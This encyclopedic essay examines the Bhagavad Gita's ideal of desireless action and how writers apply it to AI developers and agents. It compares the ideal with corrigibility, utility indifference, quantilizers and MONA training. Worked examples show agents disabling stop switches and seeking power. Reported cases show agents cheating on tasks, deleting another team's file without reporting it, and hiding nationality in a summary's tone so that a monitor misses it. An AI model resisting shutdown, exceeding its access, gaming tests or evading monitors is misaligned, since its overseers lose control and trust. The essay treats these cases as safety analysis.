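# Nishkama Karma: The Bhagavad Gita's Desireless Action as an Ideal for AI Agents

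## What the Gita means by action without desire

Nishkama karma (Sanskrit *niṣkāma karma*, "desireless action") is the ideal of doing what duty requires without attachment to the results. It comes from the Bhagavad Gita, a Sanskrit dialogue of about 700 verses within the epic Mahabharata, and it is central to karma yoga, the path to spiritual liberation through work in the world. Some recent writers, many of them South Asian, propose the ideal as a guide either for developers of artificial intelligence or for the machines themselves. These proposals rest on a handful of verses that scholars interpret in conflicting ways, and the interpretation affects what a developer or a machine would have to do.

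The dialogue opens on a battlefield, where Arjuna, a Pandava warrior, sees cousins and teachers in the opposing ranks and refuses to fight. His charioteer, the god Krishna, spends most of the poem arguing that he must. Krishna tells him that the soul survives the death of the body, that he is a warrior and this is a lawful war, and that there is a way of acting that leaves the actor free. The advice has an obvious moral difficulty, since Krishna is using it to persuade a man to kill his relatives, but readers have applied the account of action well beyond the war.

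### The verses

The best-known statement of this idea is verse 47 of chapter 2, which has four clauses. It begins, in Georg Feuerstein's translation, used in *The Ethical Dilemma in the Bhagavadgita* (Tommi Lehtonen, 2025): "In action alone is your rightful-interest". The Sanskrit noun is *adhikāra*, an entitlement or sphere of authority, so the first clause assigns Arjuna the action itself. The second denies him the fruit (*phala*), meaning the result of an action and above all the result the agent hopes to gain from it. Part of the reason is that nobody controls the outcome of an action. Later in the poem (18.14–16), Krishna lists the individual agent as only one of several factors behind any action.

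The third clause, "Let not your motive be the fruit of action", goes further. A person can accept that the world owes her nothing and still do everything for the sake of the payoff. In the fourth clause Krishna warns against attachment to inaction, which rules out the conclusion a frightened soldier would like to draw: if the results are not mine, I may as well go home. (The same clause bears on how a machine of this kind would take an order to shut down.)

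In 2.48 Krishna tells Arjuna to act while "remaining the same in success and failure", and equates yoga with that evenness. Attachment (*saṅga*) means clinging to a result, so that its gain or loss governs how one acts. Verse 2.50 describes yoga as skill in action, *karmasu kauśalam*, a phrase popular with modern writers on work. Read with 2.48, the phrase suggests that calm about results goes with good workmanship. But the first half of 2.50 concerns leaving behind the karmic effects of good and bad deeds alike, so the "skill" could be the knack of acting without accumulating such effects, rather than competence at the task.

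Chapter 3 gives Arjuna a reason to act, which the teaching described so far does not. At 3.19–20 Krishna tells him to act unattached, cites King Janaka, who reached perfection through action, and adds that the welfare or holding together of the world (*lokasamgraha*) would be reason enough. Krishna offers himself as an example at 3.22: he has nothing to gain, and he acts anyway. At 3.25 he says that the wise should work unattached, "desiring to accomplish the world's welfare". The word "desiring" is hard to reconcile with the view that Krishna forbids all desire.

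Verse 4.18, the most cryptic, praises the person who sees "inaction in action and action in inaction". Lehtonen gives two readings of this. On the metaphysical reading, God or causal necessity produces everything, so what looks like a person's deed is not really theirs. On the psychological reading, the agent works but takes the same attitude to the outcome as if she had done nothing, without counting on it to go her way or thinking of herself as its owner. The two readings are compatible, though only the second is advice a person could follow. The "action in inaction" fits Krishna's earlier statement at 3.5 that nobody stays inactive even for a moment, so Arjuna would be acting even if he refused to fight.

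### Why desireless action still involves care and purpose

A doctor who acts without desire, in the Gita's sense, still attends closely to outcomes. Treating a severe infection, she picks the antibiotic most likely to work, reads the blood results the next morning and changes the drug if the fever persists. But she gives up her personal stake in the results. She does not continue a futile operation just because she cannot bear to lose, and she treats a patient who will probably die as carefully as any other. It does not occur to her to alter the chart to protect her success rate. If the patient dies, she works out whether she made a mistake and moves on to the next patient.

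Someone who acts without desire still does her work and considers its outcome. At 6.1 Krishna says that the true renouncer does the required work whatever fruit it brings, unlike someone who merely stops working. Matthew Dasti (2020), in *Summary study of Karmayoga*, points to 18.25, where Krishna assigns action that disregards its outcome to *tamas*, the quality of darkness and inertia and the lowest of the three qualities that make up nature. For Dasti, detachment means that the outcome lies outside the agent's control and that the value of the act does not come from her stake in it. Verse 18.25 therefore counts against any reading of the Gita that would let an agent ignore the harm it does.

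The doctor also has a purpose, and the texts need more interpretation to account for it. Lehtonen reads "desireless" as dutiful rather than aimless, and identifies the aim using the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's distinction between an act's result and its consequences. The result is the change that makes the act what it is, so when someone opens a window, the result is that the window is open. The consequences are whatever the act then causes, such as fresh air or a fly in the room. Krishna's advice would then be to concentrate on the act and its result, and to let the consequences come as they may. That suits archery and gymnastics but not medicine, because the patient's recovery is a consequence of the treatment and also the whole reason for giving it. Lehtonen concedes this point for productive work in general, and proposes that the worker may seek the product but should see it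 as one link in a long chain of causes for which she takes no credit. A doctor can seek a patient's recovery in this way.

### The motivation puzzle

Many modern readers have suspected that desireless action is a contradiction in terms. The argument is short:

1. Anyone who acts intentionally acts from some desire.
2. Krishna asks Arjuna to act without desire.
3. So Krishna asks for something that nobody can do.

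The first premise has a long history in Western philosophy, where followers of David Hume hold that belief alone does not move anyone to act. People who believe there is water in a glass across the room will get up for it only if they are thirsty. On this view, a doctor who wanted nothing, not even to do her duty, would never go to see her patients.

Most interpreters reject the second premise and say that Krishna excludes only selfish desire. The vocabulary gives this reading some support, because *kāma* is narrower than the English "desire". Lehtonen notes that premodern Sanskrit authors would not normally use it for the wish for liberation. Verse 3.25 also supports the reading. Christina Chuang, whom Lehtonen cites, calls the resulting ideal "benevolent action".

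But selfishness is a poor test for which desires to exclude. Arjuna's trouble in the opening chapters is anguish over what the war will do to everyone, not greed. He says that he does not want the victory or the kingdom. A person can cling to an unselfish outcome as hard as to a selfish one, and evenness in success and failure requires letting go of both. The better version of the reply therefore excludes clinging desires, whoever benefits from them.

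In *The Desire You Are Required to Get Rid of*, Christopher Framarin (2006) rejects the premise that action requires desire. He takes the doctrine literally, as a prohibition on all desires, and distinguishes desires from goals. He argues that nobody can act without a goal, and that Indian thinkers traditionally held the same view of goals but not of desires. *Freedom and desire in the Bhagavad Gītā*, a dissertation on karma yoga, also denies that desire is necessary for action in the Gita's own theory, and identifies four types of desireless action in the text.

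If desire does not move the agent, a belief about duty might. Dasti gives the example of a man looking after a girl who, if asked why, need only answer that he is her father. Dasti also finds the spirit of sacrifice, the maintenance of the world and the search for self-knowledge as motives in the poem, and given these, thinks the puzzle of how anyone acts without desire is not very pressing. A Humean will answer that the father must at least want to do what fathers ought to do.

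The argument depends on what "desire" means, and no single sense makes both premises plausible. If a desire is any state that disposes someone to act, the first premise, that action requires desire, is true by definition. But the second, that Krishna tells Arjuna to act without desire, is then false, because he never tells Arjuna to have no such states. If a desire is a craving, with hope beforehand and elation or misery afterwards, the second premise is true but the first looks doubtful, since people do many things without craving anything. Lehtonen objects to Framarin that people with no desires would have to act like automata, which doesn't fit a poem in which a man deliberates and changes his mind. The objection overlooks the distinction between goals and desires, since an agent with a goal can deliberate about how to reach it. It remains uncertain whether a human being can hold a goal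 for long without beginning to crave it, which is a question about psychology more than about the Gita.

### Three readings of Krishna's ethics

Even if Arjuna can act without desire, he still needs to know which actions to perform, and interpreters disagree about what Krishna thinks makes an action right.

Amber Carpenter argues in *Questioning Kṛṣṇa’s Kantianism* that the common view of Krishna and Arjuna gets both characters wrong. That view, which Amartya Sen has popularized, makes Krishna a defender of duty regardless of consequences and Arjuna the one who worries about results. But Arjuna appeals to duty as firmly as Krishna does when he says that nobody may make war on family and teachers, and Krishna appeals to consequences when he tells the wise to act for the welfare of the world. The duty Krishna urges on Arjuna is *svadharma*, which belongs to a particular agent by its role or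 nature, unlike Immanuel Kant's rules for every rational being. Krishna emphasizes this by addressing Arjuna as a prince, as his mother's son and as a member of the warrior class.

Sandeep Sreekumar, as Lehtonen reports, reads Krishna as a rule-consequentialist. On this theory, an action is right if it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if everyone followed them. In Sreekumar's reading, liberation and the common good are the two consequences that are good in themselves, and one of the rules is desireless action, which requires agents to detach themselves from whatever serves their personal advantage. This reading explains *lokasamgraha* well, but liberation is harder to fit because it looks very much like a personal advantage. Lehtonen doubts that the Gita ever fully removes the suspicion of self-interest.

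Lehtonen once favoured a common-good reading as well, but now thinks it fails at chapter 11, where Krishna reveals his divine form and announces that the warriors will die whether Arjuna fights or not. Since no better outcome is available, Arjuna cannot be fighting to bring one about. Lehtonen concludes that the teaching concerns ownership. Agents are to see themselves as intermediate links in a chain of causes and claim neither the results nor praise for them, an attitude that both followers of duty and consequentialists can adopt. The argument from chapter 11 is not conclusive, because fate may have fixed the deaths without fixing the example Arjuna sets. Krishna cares about example, and says at 3.21 that other people do what the best man does. Lehtonen also wavers, allowing at one point that the solution comes close to Chuang's benevolent action.

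The readings differ in practice. Suppose a hospital's rule gives the last bed to whoever arrived first, but the second patient would benefit more from it. A doctor who follows the duty-based reading keeps the rule because doing so is her job. A rule-consequentialist keeps it if hospitals do better with such a rule. The non-ownership reading concerns how a doctor regards her decision afterwards, not who should get the bed.

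Carpenter makes the same complaint about desireless action as a whole. It is a rule about how to act, not what to do, so Arjuna could lay down his weapons and walk away while still following it. In the poem, his station in life and finally a god's command determine what he should do. Anyone who wants to give the ideal to a machine has to find another source for that guidance.

### The problem in AI

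The AI proposals answer a worry about agents that outcomes govern too completely. The standard model is the maximizer, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value by its own measure. For each available action *a* it computes

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

that is, the value U of each possible outcome *o*, weighted by the probability of that outcome given the action and added up. It then takes the action with the largest total. If U measures only the patient's survival, a forged consent form that raises the total by a hair is the action it takes. Such an agent need not feel anything, so "attachment" is an analogy, but it fits the third clause of 2.47 closely: the fruit is the only motive there is.

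Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. A maximizer will usually get more of whatever it wants if it has money and nobody switches it off. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classic statement of the thesis: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. The third claim is much stronger than the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the leading defences do not establish the third claim, and notes that many arguments for the second assume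 agents that optimize something like expected utility.

If he is right, the danger that the Gita proposals address is smaller than some of their supporters believe. His reason is still relevant to those supporters, because they hope to build roughly this kind of agent, one whose scruples stop it from sacrificing everything to one result.

Fixation on a score is easier to observe than a drive for power. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of its runs that involved cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

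The estimates for single models are rough. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the two ends of the table. Cheating here includes both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary on the way to the goal. In one case Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

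## Who proposes the ideal for AI, and who is meant to follow it

Krishna's advice seems to fit the agent that deleted another team's file to free up space, but most writers who apply nishkama karma to AI direct it at the people who build such agents. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, has used other ideas from Hindu philosophy, alone and with two co-authors, to design the controls on an AI system. Hardly anyone says that the machine itself should act without attachment, although that claim bears most directly on whether it fixates on goals or seeks power.

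### Developers

The fullest proposal, *The Bhagavad Gita as a Framework for Sattvic AI* (Adhikari, Shrestha and Neupane, 2026), comes from Nepal and objects to the Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things". It treats a company's pursuit of market share, valuation or an early launch as attachment to the fruits of action, and offers nishkama karma as the remedy. "Sattvic" comes from *sattva* (balance and clarity), the highest of the three *gunas*, or qualities, above *rajas* (passion and acquisition) and *tamas*.

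They turn the ideal into three rules for a development team. The team holds a pre-mortem to think through how the project could fail ethically. Before the company's leaders look at performance figures, an independent body examines the system and its model card, which describes the model's purpose and limitations. If a system serves the public good, the company releases it as open source unless it can justify a proprietary licence.

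The independent review is the most promising of these because it gives a company a way to produce detachment. A manager who knows that an unsafe model beats the competition has something to lose by holding it back, so withholding the scores lets the manager judge the safety report on its merits. In practice, though, managers often have a fair idea of a model's strength long before any review. The rule would restrain greedy managers as well as detached ones, which is a practical advantage but means that the Gita's teaching adds little to it.

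Open source by default is harder to defend. A company that gives a model away renounces a fruit, the licence income, but it also cannot take the model back. A model that serves the public good by helping health agencies study viruses might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. If a developer with no stake in the outcome found that risk in the pre-mortem, they could well decide to keep the model private.

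Adhikari and colleagues add a "Dharma Statement", in which a team sets out the system's duty before writing any code. For a farming system, the duty might be to help farmers keep the land fertile rather than to produce the largest yield for shareholders. Developers then carry out a "Guna Impact Assessment", forecasting and scoring the system's effects under the three qualities. Social media feeds that maximize engagement count as *rajas* and autonomous weapons as *tamas*. The classification of weapons fits awkwardly with the Gita, in which Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight. The scheme is untried, and Adhikari and colleagues leave case studies to future research.

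They also concede that goodwill will not be enough, since a company that spends extra months on ethical review loses ground to one that doesn't. They propose ethics councils with a veto, along with disclosure rules and certification that would make responsible development profitable. That may be good policy, but it works by changing the fruits of action, so even a company attached to profit will develop carefully once doing so is profitable.

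Neupane, one of the three co-authors, had published a similar scheme a month earlier. *A Bhagavad Gita Lens on Building Ethical AI for Business* (Neupane, 2026) gives company leaders four questions to ask before a project starts, about its duty, its possible harms, its gunas and their own attachment. The last is the "Nishkama Check", in which a leader asks the team whether it would build the product just as carefully if it knew that a competitor would launch first and get the early praise. Neupane's example is a medical assistant. An attached team skips the final round of bias testing to satisfy investors this quarter, while a detached team takes three more months and accepts that a rival may launch first.

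The check addresses motive more directly than anything in the later paper, and it fits Krishna's call for evenness in success and failure. But a team can say yes without giving anything up. Neupane also imagines a model company, DharmaTech, that ties bonuses and promotions to users' well-being and fairness audits as well as to revenue. These are better fruits than revenue alone, but the staff would still be working for them and would have a reason to make the well-being scores look good.

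Neupane would not ask AI to practise detachment, holding that it has no *atman*, or conscious self, and that responsibility stays with its makers. Other writers also address people. Hoque, in *What the ‘Bhagavad Gita’ can teach us about AI*, takes Krishna's remark that nobody can avoid acting and applies it to the choices people make about the technology. Banerjee, in *The Soul in the Machine*, bases a framework for responsible AI in India on the Hindu reformer Swami Vivekananda, and one of its principles is service to marginalized people.

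Adhikari and colleagues overstate the novelty of their February paper when they call it the first application of the Gita to create a "structured and operational pathway" to ethical and sustainable AI. Neupane's January checklist already had a pre-mortem, a rating by gunas and a test for attachment. Before that, Danika and Wiranata (2025), in *AI dan Konsep Dharma*, had suggested karma yoga as a basis for AI ethics that stresses process and responsibility over efficiency and performance. They cite a 2024 work by D. P. Ghosh that models cooperation between humans and machines on the Gita. Their own evidence is thin, since they report interviews with Hindu leaders and AI experts but describe the results in one passage as a simulation. The February paper adds the link to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and some of the procedures, including the independent review.

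### Governance

Carpenter's complaint that desireless action doesn't specify what anyone should do applies to all these schemes, but Varshney's *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) contains a possible answer. Varshney argues that AI companies train one largely Western set of values into their language models and treat it as universal. He prefers a distinction from Hindu ethics between common duties (*sādhāraṇa-dharma*), such as telling the truth and not harming living beings, and duties that depend on the context (*viśeṣa-dharma*). For example, a soldier can believe in non-harm and still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor can believe in truthfulness and still lie to a patient to prevent a shock.

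Viśeṣa-dharma is close to svadharma, the personal duty that Krishna urges Arjuna to follow. Varshney avoids the term svadharma partly because it would encourage people to think of language models as persons.

His technical proposal uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to adjust a trained model. The original weights *W* stay as they are, and training produces a small correction, so that the model runs on

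*W* + *BA*.

If *W* is a *d* × *d* table of numbers, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *d*, with *r* much smaller than *d*. For *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. With so few numbers to train, a community could make such a correction from its own values, including values it expresses in stories or art instead of rules, and share it in an open library. A separate program, the orchestrator, would then choose which corrections to apply to each request based on the situation, so a hospital's assistant might get a different set from a school's.

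This would give an AI agent something like the duties of a role, but Varshney does not propose non-attachment. He suggests a contextual bandit for the orchestrator, which is an algorithm explicitly driven by results. It tries different options, receives a reward for each choice and learns which option brings the most reward in which circumstances.

Testing is also a problem because, according to Varshney, benchmarks exist for common harms such as hate speech but not for harms specific to a context. The doctrine of karma, on which people earn merit or demerit by following or neglecting their duty, doesn't help, because the texts rarely explain how merit and demerit are determined. A community could also give a model dangerous duties. Varshney dismisses the worry about models with few controls as paternalistic, but this doesn't reduce the risk.

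In *An Advaita Vedānta Approach to Agentic AI Identity and Governance* (2026), Hari Hayagreevan, Jordan McAfoose and Varshney build a judge into the agent. Advaita Vedānta is the school of Hindu philosophy that identifies the true self with ultimate reality. Varshney summarizes the design in the AI and Faith essay *AI Governance and Vedānta*. The design follows a standard arrangement in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. One component, the actor, picks actions, and another, the critic, estimates how good each action is. Training makes the actor more likely to pick actions the critic rates highly. In the "asymmetric" version Varshney has in mind, the critic has information the actor lacks.

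He calls the actor *saṅkalpa*, meaning intention or resolve, and models the critic on Īśvara, the Lord, as an all-knowing judge within. The critic rates actions on whether they complete the immediate task and on *śreya*, the long-term good of society. One simple way to write such a rating for an action *a* in a situation *s* is

Q(*s*, *a*) = T(*s*, *a*) + λ G(*s*, *a*),

where T is the expected success at the task, G is the expected long-term benefit to society, and λ sets how much the second counts against the first. The design also includes an unalterable record of the agent's conduct, which gives it a lasting identity when its owners change the hardware or software.

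Such an agent would be better than one that optimizes only for its task. Forging a consent form might raise T slightly, but it would damage patients' trust in the hospital, so with a large enough λ the critic would rate the forgery below an honest attempt.

The agent is still not detached, because T and G both measure results and training pushes it towards a higher total. If it learned perfectly, it would behave like a maximizer with a broader measure of value and take over the hospital's budget if the expected benefit to society were large enough. The Sanskrit terms make the mismatch clearer. In Vedānta, Īśvara hands out the fruits of action, so the critic's rating corresponds to the fruit. At 6.2 of the Gita, Krishna says that nobody becomes a yogi without giving up *saṅkalpa*.

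A defender could reply that how an agent acquired a disposition doesn't settle what the disposition is. Medical schools select students partly on exam results, and a doctor selected this way can still treat patients out of duty. Training on results might likewise produce an agent that does its job and ignores the rating. To find out, a tester could give the agent an easy way to raise its rating outside its role, such as editing the records that the critic reads. An agent that took the opportunity would be attached to its rating. The reply is weaker if the critic keeps running after training and helps to choose actions, because the agent would then always act partly on expected results.

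A critic closer to the Gita would rate each decision on what the agent knew when it made it, much as a good hospital reviews a surgeon's judgement the same way whether the patient lived or died. Varshney does not take this approach or claim that his agent is detached. He mentions the fruits of action only to say that an AI cannot experience them.

### The agent itself

A limited search found one author who proposes that the machine itself should act without attachment, and none who argues that this would keep it from seeking power. The search did not specifically target forums, PhilArchive or SSRN, so it may have missed other authors.

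The one author who proposes this ideal is Vedant, a blogger who also writes about military leadership. In *The Dharma of Algorithms* (2025), Vedant quotes Krishna's line about the right to action alone and concludes that "Algorithms should act based on righteous logic, not reward-driven patterns." For instance, Vedant argues that a social media algorithm should promote posts that serve truth and well-being, and should not promote a post merely because it increases engagement, which Vedant equates with *phala*. Another essay, *The Digital Kurukshetra and the Uploaded Soul* (Vedant, 2025), imagines algorithms trained on principles from the Gita, including "detachment from greed".

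Vedant's social media example does not illustrate non-attachment. An algorithm that ranks posts by their effect on well-being has a better target than one that ranks them by clicks, but it can pursue that target just as single-mindedly. Vedant has changed only U in the maximizer's formula. Vedant also reads *samatva*, evenness, as a demand that algorithms treat all outcomes fairly and neutrally. In 2.48, however, evenness concerns the agent's own success and failure, though Krishna also praises an even attitude to friend and foe (6.9).

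The closest match to the safety argument comes from Buddhism. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a "mindfulness" module that would monitor an AI's computations and subgoals for signs of attachment and prompt corrections when a new subgoal conflicts with ethical constraints. This is more specific than Vedant's suggestion because it monitors subgoals, where a drive for power would probably first appear. A forum post, *Non-Dualism and AI Morality*, applies Advaita to AI safety in another way, by proposing to base an AI's morality on the recognition of shared being.

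Gurcharan Das, who has written a book on the Mahabharata, describes AI behavior that looks like the ideal but does not connect it with desireless action. In *The Gita, AI, and I* (2025), he calls ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude his interns and says that when he points out a mistake they try again "without a hint of complaint or the need for approval". In the version published by The Globalist, *The Gita, AI and I* (2025), he says that AI has no purposes of its own, which would leave it with no fruit to renounce.

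A chatbot's politeness would be poor evidence of detachment, because developers often train chatbots on people's judgements of which answers they prefer, which comes close to rewarding approval. Das is troubled by his "lack of ownership" of what the AI finds for him, but on Lehtonen's reading of the Gita, Krishna recommends giving up ownership of results.

### Would non-attachment limit power-seeking?

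The strong claim needs an argument that none of these writers gives. Combining Vedant's sentence with instrumental convergence produces the following:

1. An agent seeks power beyond what its task needs only because that power would make some result it is attached to more likely.
2. An agent that practises nishkama karma is attached to no result and does what its duty requires.
3. So attachment gives it no reason to seek such power.
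4. Its duty does not require such power either.
5. So it will not seek power beyond what its task needs.

The first premise is too strong. An agent might also gather resources out of habit, because doing so was rewarded in training, or because it imitates people who do. The premise also treats desires and goals as the same thing, though Framarin separates them. Suppose an AI has the goal of curing a patient but feels no craving. More computing power would still raise the chance of a cure, so the goal alone gives the AI a reason to seek more. Removing a craving, if a machine can have one, would not remove that reason.

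The argument works only if non-attachment affects what an agent chooses. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task with the access it was given, and could raise that to 99% by using an administrator's password it has found. An attached agent would use the password, while a detached one would stay within its role and report the failure if the task failed. This reading makes the case against goal-fixation fairly strong, because an agent that accepts success and failure equally has no reason to break a rule to avoid failing. The agent that deleted another team's file could instead have reported that it was unable to free the space safely.

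Power is harder to rule out because of the fourth premise. Arjuna's duty is to fight a war for a kingdom. At 11.33 Krishna tells him to conquer his enemies and enjoy a prosperous realm, and at 18.43 he lists lordship among the natural duties of a warrior. So Arjuna, whom Krishna teaches to act without attachment, acquires a great deal of power by doing his duty. An AI whose duty was to process invoices from one account would have little reason to acquire power, but one whose duty was to prevent pandemics could find reasons to take control of laboratories, borders and budgets, even without being attached to the result.

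## How desireless action compares with mild optimization and corrigibility

Telling an AI to give up attachment to the fruit of its actions is too vague unless we specify what the fruit is. For Arjuna, it is victory and a kingdom. For an AI, it could be the reward signal from its training, success at its task, or its own survival and power. AI safety researchers have tried to make agents less attached to each of these, and some of their designs come close to what Krishna recommends.

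### What counts as fruit for an AI

An agent attached to its reward might edit the records that determine it or block the sensor that measures it, which a detached agent would have no reason to do. Detachment should not make training much less effective, because training changes a model whether or not the model is trying to score well. But detachment is hard to train for, because an agent that wants to do the job usually behaves just like one that wants a high score, and when they differ, the one that wants a high score usually scores higher.

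Detachment from success is nearer to what Krishna asks of Arjuna. It would remove the motive to cheat on a task the agent can't complete honestly. But the agent might give up too easily. A coding agent may need forty attempts to fix a fault, and one that didn't mind failing could stop after three and honestly report that it had failed. In the Gita, persistence is supposed to come from duty. At 18.26, Krishna describes the best kind of agent as full of firmness and zeal, yet unchanged by success or failure. Whether training can produce both persistence and detachment is an open question.

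An agent detached from its own survival and power would let its operators switch it off or cut its access. It would also have no motive of its own to resist a saboteur, which would be a problem if it were monitoring patients overnight. The drive for survival and power may be weaker in other agents than many people fear. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Convergence?* that randomly chosen desires would not bias an agent towards survival or resources, though they would bias it towards choices that leave less to chance and keep more options open.

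### An agent that expects a stop order

Suppose an agent values finishing a job at 1 and being stopped at 0. It thinks there is a 0.3 probability that its operators will order it to stop, and it can disable the stop mechanism at a cost of 0.05. Its options are worth:

- leave the switch alone: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70
- disable the switch: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

A maximizer disables the switch, and would do so for any penalty below 0.3. It resists being stopped only because a stopped agent doesn't finish the job, since it places no value on its own survival.

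In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in a general form. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with correction by its programmers, doesn't deceive them, maintains safety measures such as stop buttons, and ensures that any agents it builds are corrigible too.

Giving the agent a fixed reward *c* for obeying a stop order can fail in two ways. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.7 + 0.3*c*, so the agent still disables it if *c* is below about 0.83. If *c* is 1.5, the agent would rather be stopped than finish, and it might do something alarming to provoke the order. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results.

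An agent rewarded too highly for shutting down has something like the attachment to inaction that Krishna warns against in 2.47. This disposition might still be useful in a machine. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes building such an agent on purpose. If it learned to escape human control and reached its own off-button, it would press the button and do no further harm. Goldstein thinks the risk of it manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious.

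Utility indifference sets the payment more precisely. The idea goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy a misbehaving AI. An AI that minded being destroyed would try to take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong asks what would happen if it were indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, an agent that has taken action *a* and then receives a stop order gets a payment of

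E[value of working | no stop, *a*] − E[value of shutting down | stop, *a*].

The first term replaces what the agent loses by being stopped, and the second cancels anything it would gain from being stopped. In the example, shutting down is worth 0 and finishing is worth 1, so the added reward is 1. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.00, and disabling it is still worth 0.95. The agent leaves it alone, and would do so even if disabling it reduced its reward only very slightly.

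The result looks like detachment, but the agent wants to finish as much as it ever did. Its designers have compensated it for being interrupted, like a builder whose contract pays in full if the client cancels. Utility indifference makes the agent even-minded only about whether it keeps working or is stopped, whereas Krishna asks for evenness between success and failure.

Soares and colleagues give an example of the trouble this remaining attachment can cause. An agent receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses its stop button whenever the coin lands tails. It then goes unstopped only when the coin lands heads, which raises its reward for being stopped to 10. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, and the agent has itself stopped to escape bad news. An agent that was even in success and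 failure would have no use for the arm.

The other fault concerns the machines the agent builds. If it writes software for heavy construction equipment, it will not make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the equipment obeys stop orders, because its compensation offsets whatever goes wrong after a stop. An agent with a duty to remain stoppable would make that sacrifice.

The detached agent does better on both points, but the comparison unfairly favors it. Soares and colleagues could find these faults because they had written their agent as a formula. Vedant, who wants algorithms to act without attachment, has not done this, and a formula for detachment might have faults of its own.

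"Corrigibility" does share one principle with the Gita: both aim to remove the motive for unwanted behavior, not just restrain the behavior. The paper rejects adding penalties to an agent that already has reasons to deceive its programmers, and compares this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. It warns against building "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot." In verse 3.6, Krishna says that anyone who restrains the body while the mind dwells on the objects of desire is a hypocrite.

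### Limiting how hard an agent optimizes

Mild optimization keeps the agent's goal but limits how hard the agent pursues it. A well-known example is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented at a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary, explains how the quantilizer chooses a plan. The designers start with a distribution of plans they trust, such as the plans a human would be likely to follow. The quantilizer ranks these plans by expected value, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random.

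Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans for the job, one of them disables the switch, and *q* is 0.1. The quantilizer keeps 100 plans and picks one of them at random, so the chance that it picks the plan that disables the switch is at most 1%. A maximizer would be certain to pick that plan if it ranked highest.

In general, no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of drawing a plan from that distribution, even if nobody knows in advance which plans are harmful. According to *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, no other method that obeys the same 1/*q* limit gets more expected value.

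The guarantee depends on how rarely plans in the trusted distribution disable the switch. If a tenth of them did, they could fill the entire top tenth, in which case the agent would be certain to disable it. The risk also grows with repetition. At 1% per job, an agent that drew a fresh plan for each of 100 jobs would have a 63% chance of disabling the switch at least once. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

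A quantilizer holds back its effort, while the Gita asks for full effort with less attachment to the result. Krishna would tell a surgeon to choose the best operation she can and accept it if the patient dies, whereas a quantilizer in her place would choose at random among the better operations that surgeons perform. The quantilizer would therefore sometimes do worse work than a desireless agent, but its designers can calculate a limit on the harm, which nobody can do for a disposition like desirelessness.

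The trusted distribution is somewhat like svadharma, since both tie the agent to what is proper for someone in its position. They differ when duty requires something unusual. A nurse who finds that her whole ward falsifies its records has a duty to report it, but a distribution based on how nurses on that ward behave would make reporting very unlikely.

### Training on approval instead of results

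The closest technical match to the Gita's ideal is a way of training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describe "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each step for the sum of its immediate reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be:

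ordinary training: *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + *r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: *r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward for step *i* and *A*ᵢ is the overseer's approval, which must not depend on how things turn out. In the stop-order case, ordinary training would reinforce disabling the switch, because the agent tends to finish the job afterward and finishing is rewarded. Under MONA, finishing the job adds no reward to the earlier step, so the agent learns to disable the switch only if the overseer thinks that is a good idea.

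The researchers tested the method in three settings where an agent could cheat over several steps. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

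In another setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer in the data. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary was more negative when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, though a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA agent made decisions about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

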